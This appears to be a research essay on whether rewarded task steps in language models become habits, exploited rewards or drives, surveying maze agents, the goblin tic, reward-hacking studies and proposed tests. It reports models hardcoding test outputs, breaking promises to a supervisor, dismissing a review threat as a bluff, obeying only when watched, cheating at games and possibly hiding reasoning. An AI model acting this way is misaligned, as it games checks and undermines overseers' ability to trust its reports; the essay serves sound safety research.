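|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
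| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

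These results support the objection that varied training teaches a model to pursue the outcome, but only if the training varies in the right way. The original keys-and-chests agent trained on many different mazes, but this did not help because keys were always scarce. Similarly, a language model can train on a wide range of questions without learning that searching is only a means to an answer.

Training on questions that the model can answer from memory doesn't distinguish searching as an end in itself from searching as a means to a correct answer if searching doesn't reduce the reward, as was the case in Tang and colleagues' outcome-only training. The tool-free requests that Abdelaziz and colleagues included do distinguish them, because any tool call forfeited the reward. A step bonus works in the opposite direction, since it can reward the step even on tasks where it is useless.

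Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find separating tasks automatically. The method looks for tasks where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible reward, and trains on them more often. An agent that pursues keys too much does badly when keys are plentiful, so the method would repeatedly train it on those levels. They prove that if training makes the agent's largest shortfall nearly as small as possible, its reward can't be far below the best possible in any level.

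In experiments, the method could usually handle rarer conflicts than ordinary training could. But in the keys and chests task, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had already earned, and this estimate was often too low in levels with few chests. Developers of language models could face a similar problem, because they may not know how well a model could have done without the step.

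The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 maze agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then trained them on a second goal. The agents kept a preference for the first object's features, even when the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it was stronger, and they developed a weaker preference for the second object's new feature.

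Suppose a developer rewards searches early in training and only correct answers later. Searching would still come before many correct answers, so it would be like the feature that both objects share. The early training could strengthen an interest in searching and make the model slower to learn to value the answer. This is only an analogy, since Brown and Young studied which objects small agents seek, not which steps they take. It fits the visual models that kept calling tools often after their tool rewards ended, but habit would explain their behavior just as well.

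### What a language model already knows

A maze agent has to learn everything from its training, because nobody can tell it that keys are for opening chests. A language model has already learned from text what questions, instructions and search engines are for, and each task is explained to it in words. Further training can strengthen its existing tendency to do what it is asked, which may be easier than creating a new interest in searching. This is a strong reason to doubt that the maze results will carry over directly to language models.

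But a language model already has concepts of rewards, graders and tests when reinforcement learning starts, so it can think about reward straight away. Training can strengthen those thoughts if they lead to higher scores. This weakens one argument against reward-seeking, that a system's main motives would form before it learned what reward was.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this happens. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

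Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. Other explanations are possible, such as that the late version learned the documents better, but the researchers checked several and none accounted well for the change.

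The late version understood promises and the developer's wishes, but still sided with the grader. However, a model with a drive to use the tool or complete the task for its own sake should have broken the promise often, whatever it believed about the grader. The fall to 9% therefore looks much more like an exploited reward than a drive. The study did not test needless searching or checking, though, and models could have different motives for different behaviours.

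### What reward hacking shows

The reward hacking that became common in 2025 raises similar questions. Coding models often cheated on tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. Such cheating shows that a model found an unintended way to score well, but not that it wanted reward. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would choose a higher score over a completed task, and might try to change the score directly. Nearly all known cases involve unintended solutions instead.

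A contrary reading is that models such as o3 do pursue something close to reward, roughly "getting the task marked as solved", at least in coding. They sometimes cheat in new ways that training never specifically rewarded, which is hard to explain if they have only memorised a collection of tricks. A model's written reasoning can't settle whether this reading is right, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, or may be repeating something it has read about AI.

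Højmark and colleagues offer some evidence on this dispute. They note that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general interest in reward. If reward hacking involved only such tricks, training a model to hack should not make it care more about a grader's preferences on unrelated matters.

One experiment used documents about two equivalent ways of building a list in Python, in which the grader preferred one way and another authority preferred the other. Swapping the preferences changed how often gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, followed the grader's choice by an average of 33 percentage points. For a version trained to hack rewards, the change was 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, training it to hack rewards increased the change from 2 to 15 points.

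So training on specific ways to cheat can make a model more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect varies greatly. This fits the argument that training can favor a goal that applies everywhere over separate tricks. If step rewards worked the same way, a model rewarded for many different steps might learn to look for whatever is being rewarded, rather than come to want any of the steps. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model that is more responsive to graders wants their approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

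### A drive that loses reward

If a drive makes a model give up correct answers, the model should also lose reward, so training should weaken the drive. Carlsmith similarly argues that until a model understands its situation, training penalises schemer-like goals whenever they cause the model to sacrifice reward.

But training can only remove a drive when following it lowers the reward. Wanting every key was harmless while keys were scarce, and hurt performance only in the test mazes. A model could similarly develop a drive to search while searches carry no penalty, and the drive might do no harm until the model has to meet a deadline. If each search earns a bonus, the drive can also persist even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

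The lack of conflict in training also makes a drive less likely to form. A model with a drive to search, unlike one with only a habit, would work around obstacles to searching. If nothing prevents searches in training, the model never earns reward for doing this. Redwood Research's argument that unused reasoning may fade could also apply here, which would leave the model with only a habit.

Whether a rewarded step becomes an end in itself depends on how the model represents the step. If the model searches only in response to certain kinds of question, it has no reason to get around a ban on searching. If searching is a goal that the model can plan for, it could get around the ban without special training, using the same skills that help it get around a missing file or a broken tool. Carlsmith raises the possibility that a model's goals are part of "a tangled kludge of local heuristics" rather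 than clearly separate from its abilities. Such a model might plan ways to keep searching despite a ban in a coding task, where it has often had to work around obstacles, but stop when a user forbids searching in an ordinary conversation.

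## Do rewarded habits spread to settings where they earned nothing?

If a model has a drive toward a step, the behaviour should also appear outside the setting that rewarded it. But a habit can also spread if the new setting contains a cue the model learned in the old one. Telling the two apart therefore depends on what triggers the behaviour.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In the best-documented case from a commercial product, OpenAI's models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The company explains why in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

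Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and the company found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This option added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) for the model to be a playful mentor. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt's instruction to use playful language explains part of the gap.

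OpenAI checked whether training had contributed by comparing reinforcement learning outputs with and without the creature words on the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was unintentionally higher for outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins increased with the prompt during training, they also increased without it, by nearly the same proportion. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, the word's probability grows by about the same factor everywhere, as long as it stays rare. For example, mentions might go from one reply in 50 to one in 25 with the prompt, and from one in 5,000 to one in 2,500 without it. OpenAI didn't test this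 explanation, but it would produce the observed pattern even if the model had no drive to talk about goblins.

The word also spread because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

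The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the company instructed its coding agent, Codex, to avoid mentioning creatures.

This is good evidence that a reward given in one condition can change a leading model's behaviour in others. It is weaker evidence of how far the reward alone spread the habit, because of the reused data and the lack of a reported comparison model trained without the reward. Mentioning a goblin is also a choice of word rather than a task step. It doesn't delay the answer or use up a turn, so the case can't show whether the model would give anything up to do it.

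A May 2026 essay, *the goblins are the paperclips*, compares the goblin case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns every available resource into them. The essay treats the goblins as confirming one part of that story, that a narrow reward shapes behaviour far outside its intended setting. But it concedes that "There is no agent" in the goblin case, which would make a drive unlikely.

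Its practical warning is more persuasive. People noticed the goblins because the word is easy to search for, but a change in how often a model calls its tools is much harder to spot. To count calculator hacking, for example, OpenAI needed a grading model that also read the private reasoning.

### Why some behaviours stay where they were trained

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a controlled follow-up, trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. The training used imitation, so it resembles the reuse of data more than the original reward. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly did not spread to other prompts. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

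When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned them in 56.0% of replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes the default persona would therefore change behaviour under other prompts too, while training under an unusual persona would mostly affect behaviour under that persona.

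They tested this on 120 trained models, using four behaviours and 15 training prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the behaviour stayed limited to that prompt after training, with average correlations of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. Averaged over three distinctive training prompts, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of replies under the prompt it had trained with and 0.4% under others. But if the model had first trained on goblins with no system prompt, the same later training produced rates of 72.8% under the training prompt and 68.0% under others. The first round alone produced a rate of 46.4% under the other prompts, so the second round added more than 20 points under prompts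 it didn't use. This may be partly why goblins spread so easily at OpenAI, where models go through many rounds of training.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the trained models' activations with those of the untrained model. When goblins appeared only with their prompt, replacing the activations at the prompt's tokens removed many of them. When goblins had spread, the replacement worked at the tokens that introduce every reply. We would expect the first result from a habit that depends on a cue, and the second suggests a habit whose cue is present in every conversation.

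A further experiment used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen model to write programs. A faulty grader accepted any checking function the model supplied, even an empty one. After training under a prompt about being an expert programmer, the model combined a wrong solution with its own fake check in 49.8% of responses. Under a prompt that told it not to resort to reward hacking, the rate was 53.6%.

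This disobedience may not reflect a drive. Every problem named the checking function, so the cue for the trick was present under both prompts. The ban also made no clear difference, which suggests that this small model didn't associate the phrase "reward hacking" with what it was doing. The experiment didn't test whether the model followed other instructions any better.

When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for behaving differently from the original model when given no system prompt, fake checks fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts they tested, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. This fits their account of the default persona. But the penalty may also have kept the model from trying fake checks often enough to learn them, since they nearly disappeared even under the training prompt.

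### Irrelevant tags and needless searches

*Spurious Tool Use* tests how tool calls, one kind of task step, spread. The researchers used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which typically benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which typically benefit from running Python code. The model could use either tool on any question. In each run, the researchers attached an irrelevant tag to all the questions of one kind. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so searching earned no reward of its own.

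They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag. The table shows search rates, in per cent, after training with different tags on the factual questions.

| Training | Grade-school problems: tag | No tag | Harder problems: tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 40.1 | 0.9 | 22.6 | 2.7 |
| Label reading "reference" | 21.3 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
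| Instruction to mark the final answer | 9.5 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 1.7 |
| No tags in training, tested with the web index label | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Web index label, plus a penalty for needless calls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the grade-school problems, the web index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points. The label had almost no effect on a model trained without tags, so the searches came from the training, not the wording alone.

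Training did not push the model to distinguish the tag from a real need to search, because either one would have led it to search on the same factual questions.

In the opposite arrangement, the researchers put code-like tags, such as the header of a programming notebook, on the mathematics problems. These tags hardly increased needless Python calls on factual questions. The model had not learned to use Python well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If attempts with Python calls succeed no more often than attempts without them, GRPO does not strengthen the calls, and the tag has no strong tendency to trigger.

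Code-like tags might also just be weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the tags. With code-like tags on the factual questions, the model still learned to search, but the tags raised searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. Search-like tags on the mathematics problems did not meaningfully increase needless Python calls. The effect seems to require both a tool that the model has learned to use and a tag that already suggests that tool. The model probably learned to connect the tag with the tool from ordinary text, where web indexes and searching appear together.

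The tag also had to be a fairly reliable sign that a question called for a search. The researchers tested this with one tag, the instruction to mark the final answer, by varying the share of tagged training questions that called for a search. At 80%, the tag still raised searches on the harder problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect was gone. Developers can't count on a similar threshold elsewhere, since the researchers varied the share for only one tag and ran each version once.

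To remove the habit, the researchers had a judge model decide whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 points for each needless one, so two needless calls cancelled out the reward for a correct answer. After this training, the tags changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and math accuracy did not fall.

The training data contained no tagged mathematics problems, so the penalty never applied to the combination the researchers tested. The model must have learned a more general restraint. It may have become better at judging when to search, or it may just have searched less on all questions. The study doesn't report how often the model still searched on factual questions, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

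Before the researchers added the penalty, they rewarded only outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that, even without a reward for the step itself, a useful step can spread to settings where it doesn't help. A bonus for every search might strengthen the tendency, but the researchers didn't test one.

### A useless key

Language models can also be drawn to a step that nobody is known to have rewarded. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers took gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and without training it, told it to reach the goal of mazes drawn in text in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

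The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it toward the key. But it made few inefficient moves overall and almost always reached the goal.

In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the paths should do so about half the time. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but there were only about 100 runs of each kind, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

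The researchers suggest that the task in the prompt competed with associations from earlier training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, learned to collect keys in training that rewarded it for opening chests.

The prompt may also have contributed. Even in mazes with no door, it explained how keys open doors and included an instruction to pick up the key before trying to open a door. A model that followed this instruction too literally might fetch the key just in case.

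### A habit tied to cues

These results look more like habits than drives. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) uses psychology's distinction between goal-directed and habitual actions. People take a goal-directed action for the outcome they expect, but they take a habitual action in response to a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, whatever the outcome is now worth.

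The searches on tagged problems fit the description of a habit. The search tool was available on every mathematics problem, so a model with a drive to search could have used it on all of them, but this model searched on fewer than 3% of untagged problems. It also wasn't exploiting a step reward, because the training had none.

The model also lost little accuracy by searching. With the web index label, it got 83.0% of grade-school problems right, versus 84.4% without it, even though it searched far more often. The instruction to mark the final answer lowered accuracy much more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. But the search rate was only 9.5%, so searches could not account for the whole 11.8-point drop even if every one had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

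The model's mentions of goblins are harder to classify as a habit or a drive by what triggers them, because they spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt. A habit can appear as widely as a drive would if its trigger is present in every conversation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model looked for opportunities to mention goblins.

Going for the key is the closest of these cases to a drive, because the model sometimes took extra steps toward it although it was told to take as few as possible. Still, the model left the key alone in most runs without a door, and the prompt had given it some reason to think that keys mattered.

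Brown and Young show what stronger evidence could look like. They placed their small maze agents in mazes with two objects, including some with shapes and a colour the agents had never seen in training. Using a single score for each object, they correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents' choices therefore formed a fairly consistent ranking that held in unfamiliar mazes. None of these studies of language models looked for a comparable ranking, in which searching would keep a stable value relative to speed or accuracy across unfamiliar tasks.

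## How can an exploited reward be told from an internalized drive?

Counting a model's needless searches can't show why it makes them. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same human action can likewise come from a goal, a habit or both. To find the cause, researchers have to change the model's situation and see how its searching changes. The table gives seven such changes, with predictions for a model that earned a bonus for each search in training.

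| Test | Exploited step reward | Step-level habit | Step-level drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that searches earn nothing | Searches fall | Searches continue where the prompt looks like training | Searches continue on unfamiliar tasks too |
| Charge for each search | Searches stop when the charge exceeds the bonus the model expects | Searches mostly stop once the charge matters | The model pays and ends with a lower score |
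| Forbid searching | The model obeys unless it expects disobedience to pay | The model mostly obeys, with slips | The model looks for a way round the ban |
| Offer a better route | The model takes the route it expects to earn more | The model takes the better route once the prompt points it out | The model searches anyway |
| Retrain without the bonus | Searches fall once the model has evidence that the bonus is gone | Searches fade first on prompts like those in the retraining | Searches fade where they lower the score but may persist elsewhere |
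| Compare versions from before and after the bonus | Searches come to depend on beliefs about scoring | Searches come to depend on features of the prompt | The model becomes willing to give up more for a search |
| Suppress an internal representation | Suppressing "this is scored" reduces searches | Suppressing the response to the cue reduces searches | Suppressing "search" as a goal also stops plans to obtain one |

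### Making the reward worthless

Animal psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell habits from goal-directed actions. Adams and Dickinson used it with rats in 1981. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then give the rat pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days. Both groups then return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

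A rat that was pressing to get the pellet should press less than the controls, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing even though it would refuse the pellet. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which moderately trained rats pressed less. *Predictive representations* (2024) says that extensively trained rats often kept pressing.

The lever delivers nothing in the final stage because a pellet the rat dislikes would directly punish pressing. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the pellets kept pressing while the lever gave nothing. When it delivered pellets again, the rats that had received only saline before the test pressed less. A habit can therefore be insensitive to the value of its outcome and still be reduced by punishment.

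The same study checked whether the pellets had lost their value. The rats kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less often, so they no longer wanted the pellets. Without such a check, a researcher could mistake goal-directed behavior for a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that weak devaluation leads to this mistake in studies of people.

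Long training does not guarantee a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found none even after extensive practice. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that were still pressing in order to get the pellet after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can produce a habit under a different procedure. In his laboratory's experiments with a tone, habits formed when every tone reliably brought a chance of food, but not when only half the tones did. The number of rewarded searches in a model's training is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a habit.

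For a language model, the search corresponds to the lever press and the bonus to the pellet. The last stage, testing without reward, needs no extra setup because a finished model's weights are fixed and it receives no reward. The middle stage, making the reward worthless, is harder to reproduce. A rat learns that the pellet is bad by getting sick, but setting the bonus to zero has no effect on a finished model unless it is told about the change or trained further.

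If the searches fall in this test, the model was probably searching for the bonus. If they continue, the test can't tell a habit from a drive. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the pellets become worthless may be acting out of habit, or it may like pressing levers. Addiction-like behavior doesn't prove habit either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking some beforehand. To identify a drive, researchers must also test whether the model seeks out the step or gives something up for it.

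### Telling a model what earns reward

The simplest version of the test tells the model in one prompt that searches do not affect the score, and in an otherwise identical prompt that they do. The difference in search rates measures how much of the model's searching is meant to earn reward.

The model may not believe the sentence, or may take it as a hint that the user dislikes searches. In the second case, a model that only wants to please the user would stop searching too. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar inference in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law preferred a certain way of writing code. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style.

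A capable model may also recognise the sentence as a test. Højmark and colleagues put conflicting preferences in prompts, such as a grader that favours single quotation marks and users who favour double ones. They compared how often models chose a style when the grader favoured it and when the other side did. GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two such conflicts. When the researchers added a one-line tag that suggested a hidden purpose, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. The prompts also failed to show more reward-seeking in the late version of o3 than in the early one, although the researchers' main experiments showed an increase.

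Those experiments instead taught the copies the belief by training them on invented documents. The grader and the other authority always disagreed, so following the grader could not be an indirect way of pleasing the other authority. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model, but the result still shows that the method can miss a preference deliberately trained into a model.

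Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew during training. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, the results changed little over training. If the model had become more responsive to the documents in general, both effects would have grown. The increase was specific to beliefs about the grader, as we would expect if the model were learning to exploit rewards.

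The same method could be applied to needless searches. One copy of the model would learn from documents that the grader rewards searches and users dislike them, and the other would learn the reverse. A large gap between their search rates would point to an exploited reward. A small gap would mean little without something like the check on the food tray, since Højmark and colleagues found that models did not always recall the documents during tasks. To provide that check, the documents could also describe a preference the grader has about quotation marks. If the model's use of quotation marks matched the grader's stated preference but its searches did not, then the model had absorbed what the documents said about the grader, and its searches did not depend on it.

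*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests more directly whether a model responds to what a reward means. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number and a grading note that gives credit for an odd number. A late version of o3, from before its safety training, often followed the note instead of the instruction. When the note described a "cost" or "loss" instead of a "reward", the model did not pursue it. A reflex triggered by any note about odd numbers would have persisted despite the new label, so the model was responding to what the note meant.

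### Price, prohibition and a better route

Penalizing a step tests what the model will give up to take it. Gerson and Aditya tried this with cheating, in a short project on why models exploit flaws in games. A model played a large version of tic-tac-toe against an opponent it was unlikely to beat fairly. A win added 10 points and a loss subtracted 1. The model could cheat, or buy a hint that showed it the best move.

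When a hint deducts 11 points, winning with one hint leaves the model at −1, the same as losing, so taking it makes no sense. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints as the deduction rose and almost none at 11 points, cheating instead. Smaller models, including o3-mini, often took the hint even at 11 points. The researchers ran only 20 games at each deduction level, but the trend was similar in chess.

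The smaller models' purchases show how a price test can mislead. A model that pays too much for a search may have a drive towards searching, or it may not have worked out the price. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests the agent's basic abilities first to avoid this kind of error. Before a price test, researchers could ask each model to choose between two amounts of points, with no search involved, and drop models that often pick the smaller amount.

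Researchers must also rule out searches that the model reasonably expects to help, since a model that underestimates its own accuracy may expect a search to improve its answer enough to offset the penalty for searching. To do this, they can give the model the answer and say that someone has verified it.

Penalizing searches still can't distinguish a drive from an exploited reward if the model expects a hidden bonus larger than the penalty. The test is more informative when the model has already learned that searches earn nothing. A model with a drive to search should then accept roughly the same penalty on many unfamiliar tasks, whereas the penalty a model accepts out of habit should depend on how closely the task resembles training.

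Breaking a ban is not clear evidence of a drive towards the banned behaviour. In the toy environment, the late version of o3 sometimes followed the grading note even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned and unwanted. The threat that a person would review its reasoning did not stop it completely either, and at times it reasoned that the threat was a bluff. Its behaviour had depended on what "reward" meant, so its disobedience looks more like the pursuit of reward than a drive towards odd numbers.

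Obedience can also be misleading evidence. In a test reported by OpenAI, the instructions forbade the late version of o3 from using code for intermediate calculations. In its private reasoning, the model considered running code anyway, noted that whoever was monitoring the conversation would see the call, and decided to obey. A model with a strong tendency to use a tool could therefore still obey a ban on it whenever the model thinks someone is watching.

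Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested prohibitions and alternatives more broadly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight settings that allowed specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. A program checked only the format, so the model could score well by inventing a summary for it.

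The researchers then told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. Exploitation fell in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started at a low rate. It dropped almost to zero in a sales task but by much less in coding tasks with a faulty test. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models they could skip a task they couldn't do. This cut invented summaries to below 3% in every model except Grok 4, which still produced them in 7% of attempts. A similar option helped less on coding tasks.

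In these results, much of the behaviour stops when the model has permission to stop, which counts against a strong drive in those cases. The remaining behaviour is ambiguous because the models may have thought that stopping would lower their scores. A test for needless searches should therefore offer an alternative that clearly scores at least as well, such as a calculator that is faster and more accurate than a search engine.

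A ban test also needs a comparison. If a model breaks a ban on searching in 10% of attempts, researchers should check how often it breaks an equally strict ban on something it was never rewarded for, such as using bullet points. Similar rates would suggest poor instruction-following. Attempts to get around the ban, such as using a command line to reach the web after losing the search tool, are stronger evidence of an internalized drive.

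### Removing the reward and comparing versions

When a model is retrained without the bonus for searching, how quickly it stops searching depends mostly on how training calculates its updates, rather than on how deeply the behaviour is fixed. This is because nothing discourages searches in groups where every answer is correct.

Suppose the developer adds a small penalty for each search to discourage searching, and each rollout contains either one search or none. The penalty affects training only when a group contains both kinds of rollout. If the model searches in 80% of rollouts, about 59% of groups of four contain both kinds. If it searches in 99%, only about 4% do. The second model will change far more slowly at first because it almost never skips the search, so its slower change is not evidence of a drive.

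The comparison is fairer if both models start at the same search rate. The order in which searching declines across tasks is also more informative than the speed of the decline. A model that has inferred that searches are no longer rewarded should cut them on all tasks at about the same time, while a habit should fade first on prompts like those in the retraining. This pattern has exceptions, because training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on others even if the model has not made that inference.

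Comparing versions of a model from before and after training shows whether a behaviour grew, and sometimes what it came to depend on. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws more often, by 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings, which fits the heavy use of coding tasks in training.

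Some of the increase was probably due to greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to cheat. The developers' rewards also differed in many ways, so the comparison links the increase to reinforcement learning as a whole and not to any step reward.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, examines o3's reasoning instead of its behaviour during one training run. OpenAI followed the model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, using tests from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

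The model also reasoned more about rewards and oversight in general, including on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this increase, because on a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning became steadily more common while the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pay more attention to how a task is scored, which it must do to exploit a step reward. It does not show that the model acts on these thoughts. In a test where a model can give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers, the model came to reason more about rewards, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

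### What a model writes about its reasons

It is hard to tell why a model searched by reading its reasoning, which is often long and contradictory. The late version of o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and sometimes called an evaluation a training environment. OpenAI's researchers often couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training.

Models also act on reasons they don't write down. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have targeted the grader without mentioning it.

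After safety training, o3 reasoned about rewards and oversight in 2.7% of its attempts at the record-falsifying test, down from 54.9%, and its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write such thoughts down. OpenAI is still trying to determine which. On another test, where a high score would prevent the model's release, the same reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

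Varying how much a model reasons can provide clues about whether it exploits flaws deliberately or out of habit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this with six models. If the exploits were habits, more reasoning might have led the models to reconsider, but all six exploited flaws more at high effort than at low effort, though the difference was unclear in three. Two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning. For the other models, the results slightly favour deliberate exploitation over habit.

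Gerson and Aditya reran games from different points so that they didn't have to rely on the model's stated reasons. In one game, o3 tried to read its opponent's code and failed. They replayed the rest of the game 20 times from just before this attempt and 20 times from just after it. o3 cheated more often in the replays that started after the attempt, even though the attempt had revealed nothing. The same method could show whether one needless search makes the next more likely, which would be a sign of a self-reinforcing habit.

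A model may behave well only when it thinks it is being graded, so researchers should also run each test in prompts that resemble ordinary use, such as replays of real conversations like those Williams and colleagues used to forecast ChatGPT's behaviour. In some replays, researchers can also tell the model that nobody records its tool calls. Searches that appear only in those replays would suggest that the model was hiding them elsewhere.

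### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone may never distinguish between some explanations. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes a case from research on helplessness. Animals that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, researchers thought these animals had learned that their actions were useless. Another possibility was that animals are passive by default and learn to overcome this when they have control. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

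To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers silenced part of rats' brains while the rats turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the second explanation.

Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic on its language model Claude Fable 5, whose activations differed between training tasks that were easy to exploit and ones that were hard to exploit. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the model uses the representation, which a classifier applied to the activations could not show on its own.

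To study searches, researchers would first look for a representation inside the model that differs depending on whether searches earn reward. If suppressing it reduced needless searches, the model was probably exploiting the reward. A representation of searching that also shaped the model's plans when it had no search tool would be evidence of a drive. Suppression can damage a model's other abilities, so researchers would have to confirm that the model could still do arithmetic and make the searches it needed.

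These methods also have trouble showing whether one motive serves another. A model might want a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and OpenAI notes that its definition of reward-seeking covers both. The tests here only check whether a model searches needlessly to get the reward, in response to the cue, or for the sake of searching.

### An experiment that could decide

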